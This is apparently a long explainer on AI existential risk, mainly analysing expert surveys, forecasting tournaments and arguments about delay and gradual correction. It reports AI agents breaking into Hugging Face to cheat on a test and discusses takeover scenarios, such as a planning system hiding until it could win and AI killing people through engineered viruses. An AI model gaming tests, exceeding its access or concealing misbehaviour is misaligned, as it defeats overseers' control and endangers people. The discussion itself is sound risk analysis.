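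The leading companies also do not build their systems to LeCun's design. They train large networks and then try to understand the result. Nothing suggests that the Hugging Face agents had any drive to dominate, which partly supports LeCun, but they still broke in. People still disagree about whether engineers can write limits that hold up against a planner smarter than they are, and whether companies would wait for a design with such limits if a less controllable one worked sooner.

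### Will there be time to fix mistakes?

People made aircraft, boilers and surgery safer by trying them, seeing what went wrong and making changes, not by reasoning everything out beforehand. Some who doubt the danger expect the same with AI. They think there will be plenty of warning before it can threaten humanity, and that what people learn from each small failure will make a large one less likely.

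Kapoor and Narayanan think events in 2026 have confirmed this. Agents started misbehaving while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was fairly small. Kapoor and Narayanan want to use that reaction to make companies legally responsible for their agents, fund research on controlling them, and set standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They would also strengthen society's defenses against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that less depends on any one AI system behaving well.

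The usual reply is that some failures allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no matter how much people learn from weak systems, they must still get the first sufficiently powerful one right.

The two sides can also draw opposite conclusions from the same incidents. Clumsy systems get caught, so people should expect to see clumsy failures first, whether AI is becoming dangerous gradually or later systems will be good at hiding. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore weak evidence about which of these futures is coming. Developers who penalise every misdeed they notice may even end up with systems that misbehave undetected.

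A better test would be an intermediate failure, bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. People who expect gradual correction think several of these will happen, while those who expect catastrophe think a system capable of planning would wait until it could win, so no intermediate failure would occur between the embarrassing ones and the fatal one.

People must also act on the warnings they get, and OpenAI missed several in the weeks before the break-in. If they did so very well in future, the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the problem grows to affect all of humanity, might fall from 40% to, say, 5%, which would lower his original total to 0.6%. A reduction that large would make gradual correction one of the most important reasons for optimism, though the remaining risk would still be higher than anyone would accept from an aircraft.

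### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics including Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, say that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public discussion in September, and argued that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy.

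Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their methods in advance and ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about catastrophe should have become less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation.

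The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but left their worries about present harms about as strong as before. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms to begin with. People seem able to worry about both at once, though the survey only measured short-term effects.

Reading a few headlines is mild exposure compared with the coverage of September 2026, and the experiments can't measure effects on limited resources such as parliamentary time and charitable money. Thorstad reports that belief in an intelligence explosion helped to shift some philanthropic giving from global health to preventing existential catastrophe. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the claim that fear of extinction crowds out other fears, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it crowds out other spending.

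Some critics suspect the motives or origins of the fear. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, although Turing and Good had the main idea decades earlier. On the worried side, *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's reassuring essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. These claims may all be accurate, and they help in deciding whom to trust, but they don't settle whether the danger is real. A company can exaggerate a real danger for profit, and a theory that people find reassuring can still be correct.

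### The cost of waiting

About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases or slow ageing, each year without it would mean a great many preventable deaths, and never building it could deprive everyone now alive of several more decades of life, or longer. Even Yudkowsky once found this sort of argument compelling, and in 2001, according to Thorstad, he declared "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" to be the interim meaning of life.

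Many people who take the danger seriously are still attracted by the benefits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think building the technology carries no risk, but he also called the technology one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

Nick Bostrom, who had earlier warned of the danger, made the most careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and that success would extend this to 1,400, roughly how long people would live if they always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. If the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, building it increases the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance of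 killing everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

Hardly anyone who wants a pause is proposing to wait for ever, though, so a fairer comparison is between building superintelligence now and building it a year later. Assume, generously to those in a hurry, that success would end all deaths at once. A year's delay then costs the lives of about 0.75% of people. It is worth it, counting only people now alive, if it reduces the risk of extinction by enough to make up for those deaths:

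| Risk of extinction if built now | Waiting a year saves lives if it cuts the risk to below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 49.6% |

For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a year of delay has to remove only about 0.7 percentage points of it to be worthwhile. That isn't a very demanding target if researchers use the year well, but they can't meet it if they learn nothing or if a less careful rival uses the year to catch up. In Bostrom's models, the best strategy is often to reach advanced capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so that safety researchers can study the real system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

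The case for hurrying, that AI will cure diseases too quickly to be worth delaying, is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI's effects will arrive too slowly to be dangerous. If new drugs must still spend years in clinical trials, a year's delay in building superintelligence would not immediately cause 60 million deaths, and may cause far fewer.

Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. Counting future generations too makes the case for waiting much stronger, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a short delay would do them very little harm.

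## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, which nobody can measure directly. One alternative is to ask the people who work on AI. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

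Later researchers asked for percentages instead of words like "substantial". This makes the answers easier to compare, though not necessarily better informed.

### Four groups of experts

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and received 170 responses from 549 invitations. They asked people to assume that somebody would eventually build "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The later AI Impacts survey uses the same name but sets a much higher bar.

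The question was then: "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 18% to existential catastrophe, but the groups differed a great deal:

| Group | Responses | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 24% |
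| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| 100 of the most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 6% |

Two-thirds of the responses came from the two most worried groups, who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. People who attend a conference on AGI may understand the danger better than other researchers, or they may go because they already believe in it. Either way, 18% is a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general thought at the time. The 8% from the most-cited authors is probably closer, though it comes from only 29 people.

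### How the AI Impacts survey works

AI Impacts surveys a broader group. It writes to everyone it can reach who published at leading AI venues in the previous year, whether or not they have shown an interest in the long-term future. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, this meant authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the two best-known machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 people responded, and in 2022, 738 did.

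In October 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal to its survey. It found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and heard back from 2,778 people, or 15%, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

The survey contains far more questions than most people would be willing to answer, so each respondent gets a random selection. One researcher might get a question about extinction in the next hundred years, while another gets a version with no time limit. Random selection should make the groups who see each version similar on average, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

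AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding a few types, such as demographic questions. The survey's design has led some readers to think, mistakenly, that most respondents refused to answer the questions about extinction.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about extreme risks. The first asked them to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and used the same five-outcome scale as Müller and Bostrom. The second asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and came in three versions.

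### The answers in 2023

Grace and colleagues received these answers to the four questions:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
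| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is odd because extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. No individual researcher made this mistake, since each saw only one of the three versions of the question, but the inconsistency suggests that the exact figures are unreliable.

The proportion of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% on the first question to 51% on the last. Answers to the first question show no consensus on whether the danger is negligible or large. About 42% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, 20% gave it 5% to just under 10%, 28% gave it 10% to just under 25%, and 10% gave it 25% or more.

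Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone might consistently hold both views by giving a 70% chance to good outcomes, 20% to neutral or mildly bad ones and 10% to extinction. A newspaper could use that person's answers to report either that AI researchers expect AI to be good for humanity or that they see a 10% chance of it killing everyone.

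The pessimists were similarly unsure of themselves, and 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Many senior researchers were worried too. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among respondents with at least twenty years in their field.

### What changed between 2016 and 2023?

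The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The year by which their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved from 2060 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys.

Researchers can expect HLMI much sooner without becoming more worried about it, because they answer the question on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. Its arrival date should affect their answers only if they think that having less time to prepare makes a bad outcome more likely.

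The median can also hide sizable changes in opinion. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and in 2023 only 38% did. The median stayed at 5% because more than half of respondents answered below 10% in both years. If three more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% in 2022, that year's median would have been at least 10%, and worry would have seemed to fall by half in 2023.

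The mean for the same question did fall, from 14% to 9%. The new venues are unlikely to explain this, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences and the four added venues had similar opinions. But the mean answer to the more direct question, about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a modest change. They do not show a clear rise or fall in researchers' worry after ChatGPT.

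Their views on an intelligence explosion were even steadier. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of HLMI. Each time, the median respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion an "about even chance" of being broadly correct.

Comparing the 2023 results with those of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors takes the record back another few years:

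| Long-run impact of HLMI | Most-cited authors, 2013 (mean) | AI Impacts respondents, 2023 (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 23% |
| On balance good | 40% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 8% | 9% |

The two surveys define HLMI differently and the first group is tiny, so small differences mean little. Still, technical researchers gave the worst outcome nearly the same probability before and after a decade in which AI went from struggling to label photographs to writing essays. If anything, some probability shifted from mildly good outcomes to mildly bad ones.

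### Do they believe the argument?

A researcher could give a 5% chance of extinction after carefully considering misaligned AI, or just because 5% sounds suitably cautious. Answers to some other questions in the 2023 survey help show what respondents had in mind.

After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, 54% of the researchers surveyed called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 5% said it was not a real problem. Most also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 30% thought it was less valuable. These answers make sense if respondents believed the problem was real but too distant to make much progress on yet, a more natural view in 2023 than now.

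The survey also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The median respondent thought only one trait, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. Many researchers therefore seem to accept the early steps of the argument from misalignment but doubt the step to power-seeking, on which Carlsmith's argument depends.

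About 55% of them also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These views are compatible, since the public could be afraid for the wrong reasons even if AI does pose a danger.

### Other questions give different impressions

In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Nearly three-quarters thought AI could soon bring revolutionary changes to society.

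The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* said the 36% "fear" such a catastrophe. They had agreed only that it was plausible, and a person can find something plausible while giving it a 1% chance. A nuclear war would also probably leave many survivors, so the result doesn't show how many thought human extinction was plausible. The result suggests that, even before ChatGPT, a large minority did not dismiss very large disasters as science fiction.

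A University College London team got a very different impression when it asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not".

That doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible. The question allows people to name their biggest worry, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could still be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found both attitudes in the same population. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, and 73% each for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful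 tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations.

The London survey is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it can't tell us what probability they would give to extinction.

### Have researchers become more worried since 2023?

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since. Its best-known figures for what AI researchers believe are therefore more than three years old. The researchers who gave those earlier answers had not seen AI agents do a day's programming on their own or break out of a test environment.

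More recent surveys of experts have mostly asked about things other than the likelihood of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power and one of the main reasons to expect a catastrophe, though some of the others may have known the idea by another name.

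In June 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland released a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks by priority (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). A ranking helps governments decide what to work on first, but it only compares the risks with each other, so it doesn't show how likely or serious any of them is.

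In 2023 AI Impacts asked 675 of the AI researchers it surveyed which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, including fewer than 5% who chose "much slower". Another 27% chose the current speed, and 38% chose a faster one.

In April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. This may not mean that researchers have become more cautious since 2023. AI Impacts respondents who were happy with the current speed that year could also have opposed going as fast as possible, so up to 62% of the respondents to that survey might have opposed it too.

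The clearest sign of a change came in November 2026, when more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Sandle saw this as evidence that unease about the pace of AI had spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

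The two figures, 35% and then more than half three years later, are not directly comparable. AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option, and it told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. A majority in a broad sample of published authors would also be much stronger evidence of what researchers think than a majority among people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk. The November result is therefore a reason to expect that researchers have become more cautious, but a poor measure of how much.

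It also doesn't provide a new estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Support for a slowdown could rise without anyone's estimate changing, because a researcher who has always put the risk at 10% may feel much more strongly about it now that AI far smarter than humans seems to be a few years away instead of a few decades.

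## Can surveys of AI researchers be trusted on this?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' 2023 survey and decided not to take it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich said that almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions, and that he would rather see money spent on assessing each risk and benefit carefully.

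Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered its critics on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025. She thinks most of the criticism comes from misunderstandings of how the survey works, though she agrees that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable".

### Who chose to answer?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results, a commenter called lilly objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks. Those researchers may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently from those who took part.

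Other surveys of AI researchers have done no better. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a similarly neutral invitation, and O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, ran the much larger University College London survey:

| Survey | People invited | Usable responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
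| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 9,407 | 582 | 6% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey.

A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from the people who don't, as happens when worried researchers are more likely to respond. Suppose 182 of 1,000 researchers, or 18%, give extinction at least a 10% chance. If 30% of these worried researchers and 10% of the others respond, the survey gets about 55 replies from worried researchers and 82 from the others. About 40% of the replies would then come from worried researchers, which is close to AI Impacts' result.

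The same sum works for other amounts of bias. The last column below does it for the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance:

| How likely worried researchers were to respond, compared with others | True share if the survey reports 40% | True share if the survey reports 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 48% |
| 2 times as likely | 25% | 41% |
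| 3 times as likely | 18% | 32% |

Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, nearly one researcher in five would still give at least a 10% chance, which is more than a fringe. The well-known median of 5% is less robust, because fewer than half of researchers would answer 5% or more once the worried ones were about 1.4 times as likely to respond.

Is a bias of that size plausible? Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her own invitation and guessed that busy senior people would tend to do the same. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

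Some groups were around one and a half times as likely to respond as others, but these gaps matter little because the groups gave similar answers. Industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5%, and senior researchers were about as worried as junior ones. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did gave a higher median of 10%, so a perfectly representative sample might have been slightly more worried.

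None of this directly measures whether worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier surveys and named the researchers' institutions, so some people could have guessed that the survey would cover it. Grace says that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond, and that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many of them could have been safety specialists.

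Grace's best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%. People who have barely thought about the question are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because of it. A threefold bias is therefore hard to believe, though a small one could still have moved the median by a percentage point or two.

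*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked almost the same question of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced for two more years, but much of the gap is probably due to who chose to attend.

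Few people who started the survey left in disgust when extinction came up. According to AI Impacts, 97% of respondents answered one type of question about extinction-level outcomes and 95% answered the other. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace also calculated that the median answer would still have been 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the later extinction question.

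Dietterich's own refusal is a different kind of problem, because his views led him to decline. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them objected to the possible effects of such research, such as drawing attention away from other problems. If many of the researchers who didn't respond feel the same way, the survey overstates the field's worry, but twelve replies are far too few to tell.

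### Did the questions suggest the answer?

The assumption of HLMI, which Dietterich criticized, doesn't explain the result. Only one of the four questions on extinction-level outcomes includes that assumption. The other three are about "future AI advances" or future advanced AI systems, and their medians were just as high or higher.

Mentioning extinction may itself have frightened respondents, and this is harder to rule out. AI Impacts asked half of them about more familiar harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before giving extinction as an example. But it eventually asked everyone for the probability of something terrible, and people who had never considered the matter may have taken the question as a hint that the answer isn't zero.

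Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. He has a point, because readers can't tell from an answer of 5% whether the respondent was imagining a rogue superintelligence or a war fought with autonomous weapons.

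Grace also concedes that the direct questions count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had something other than extinction in mind. News reports that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate what the survey found. Literal extinction could account for only a small share of that 5%.

Experts give much higher probabilities for milder disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists ranked AI risks and judged 18 of 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if the world carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean $100 billion in financial losses, which a bad hurricane can cause, or a million deaths.

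### Does 5% mean 5%?

People who rarely deal in probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, the probability they have in mind could be one in a thousand or one in a million, and much of the alarm about the survey would be due to their habit of using round numbers.

Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. If 5% meant "practically zero", it is also unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 25% meant. It is much more likely that people rounded slightly, turning 3% or 7% into 5%, so "a few per cent" is a safer description of the median.

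A result that is harder to dismiss comes from an experiment Grace and colleagues describe, in which college graduates estimated the risk to humanity's existence from AI. Some first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

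If AI researchers are equally suggestible, the 5% mostly results from the answer box. Grace doubts this because she knows of only one observation of the effect. She also notes that people who have thought more about AI risk, and so have more practice with small probabilities, do not give lower answers; their median was 9%. But people often think about a danger because it already worries them, so this doesn't settle the question. Repeating the lightning experiment with a few hundred AI researchers would be cheap and much more informative.

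### What do researchers worry about most?

O'Donovan and colleagues in London argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The team instead let people describe their greatest worry in their own words.

To find participants, they collected 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects that researchers had posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors. In the summer of 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or other research organisations. The team then read all 3,718 answers to the question about worries and sorted them by hand into about fifty categories, allowing up to three for each answer. The commonest worries, and some less common ones that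 bear on extinction, were:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, behind concerns such as privacy, inequality and the concentration of power. Its 3.4% slightly undercounts people who fear losing control of AI, because alignment and disempowerment have their own categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, told readers of Responsible AI UK that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". But the three categories together would reach only 8.4%, even if no answer fell into more than one.

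This is compatible with a median of 5%, because naming one's greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. A homeowner might put the chance of the house burning down at 1% and still name the mortgage as the biggest worry. The London results would look much the same whether every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance or a 0.001% chance.

The categories also group some very large disasters with minor harms. A researcher worried about terrorists with an engineered virus would probably count under "malicious use", along with one worried about spam.

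On other questions, the London respondents were fairly optimistic, and 87% said that AI's benefits were greater than its risks or that the two were balanced. Only 9% said that the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey the year before. This fits the AI Impacts results, where most respondents also expected good outcomes but still gave some probability to a terrible one.

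Dietterich is right that researchers disagree about whether human-level AI will arrive. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Some researchers may therefore have left extinction out because they don't expect anyone to build a machine capable of it, rather than because they think such a machine would be safe.

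O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but a question about people's single greatest worry can't support that strong a claim. The survey does show that an AI researcher picked at random in 2024 was unlikely to bring up extinction unprompted, which might surprise anyone who has read only the AI Impacts figures.

### Have they heard the argument?

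The probabilities that researchers give matter less if most of them have never studied the case for danger. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, is the best evidence on whether they have. In it, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

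Field's summary reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Even so, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them accepted a version of the idea without knowing its name.

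The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas such as scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. If that is right, more experts would worry if they learned them, and surveys of all AI researchers understate how dangerous AI looks to those who have studied the risks.

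The other explanation is self-selection. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and those who find it silly have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Virologists know more about viruses than other doctors do and may worry more about pandemics, and we should probably listen to them. But astrologers also know far more about star signs than astronomers do, and that is no reason for astronomers to study astrology.

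Self-selection is a particular problem in Field's sample. About 9% of the participants were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge, and they were much more worried than the other participants and much more familiar with the terms. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

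Field also ran a small experiment that could have helped decide between the two explanations. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random: three warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. This counts a little against ignorance as the main explanation, but a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for studying a subject. Only 87 people took part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

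### Does building AI make people good at predicting its effects?

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies and governments do, as well as on how the technology works. Similarly, an engine designer in 1900 would have been a good person to ask whether cars could one day reach 100 miles an hour, but would have had no special insight into how many people would die on the roads in 1970, which depended on speed limits, seat belts and how much people drank.

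Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. The answers also vary so much that most must be wrong, and rewording a question can double how long researchers expect to wait for HLMI. Averaging many guesses can still give a good estimate if the errors cancel out, but not if everybody has read the same articles and is wrong in the same direction.

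Researchers disagree widely even about what AI will be able to do, which they ought to know best. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famously hard math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, while another quarter gave only 30%. If experts disagree this much on a fairly technical question, there is little reason to expect them to be precise about human extinction, which nobody has a record of predicting correctly.

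Critics such as Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, see this as a reason to ignore the numbers altogether. She complains that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Dietterich, more mildly, doubts that most people who answer these surveys are doing a careful risk analysis. The survey's finding that only a tenth of them had thought a great deal about the subject suggests that he is right.

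Grace thinks the forecasts are useful, though she doesn't claim they are reliable. She says people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been very reassuring if true. A survey can refute that even if every probability in it is a guess. She adds that governments have to guess too, since any decision to speed AI up or regulate it depends on some assumption about how dangerous it is.

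Her first point holds despite all the criticisms above, since even with a threefold response bias, 18% of researchers would still give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Her second point is a good reason to look for better guesses, perhaps from people who have been right about other things.

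## Do trained forecasters and AI safety specialists agree with each other?

Superforecasters earned their name by predicting things like elections, wars and economic growth, usually no more than a couple of years ahead. AI safety specialists have no such record, but they have spent much longer thinking about how AI could go wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with experts on threats to humanity and offered them money for persuading one another.

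### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, and then in mixed teams. The organisers couldn't check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes for accuracy, so participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and the organisers rewarded those who predicted them well.

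Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
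| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity this century, but only about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters.

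Much of the debate was about whether an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that it could use engineered viruses or attack supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

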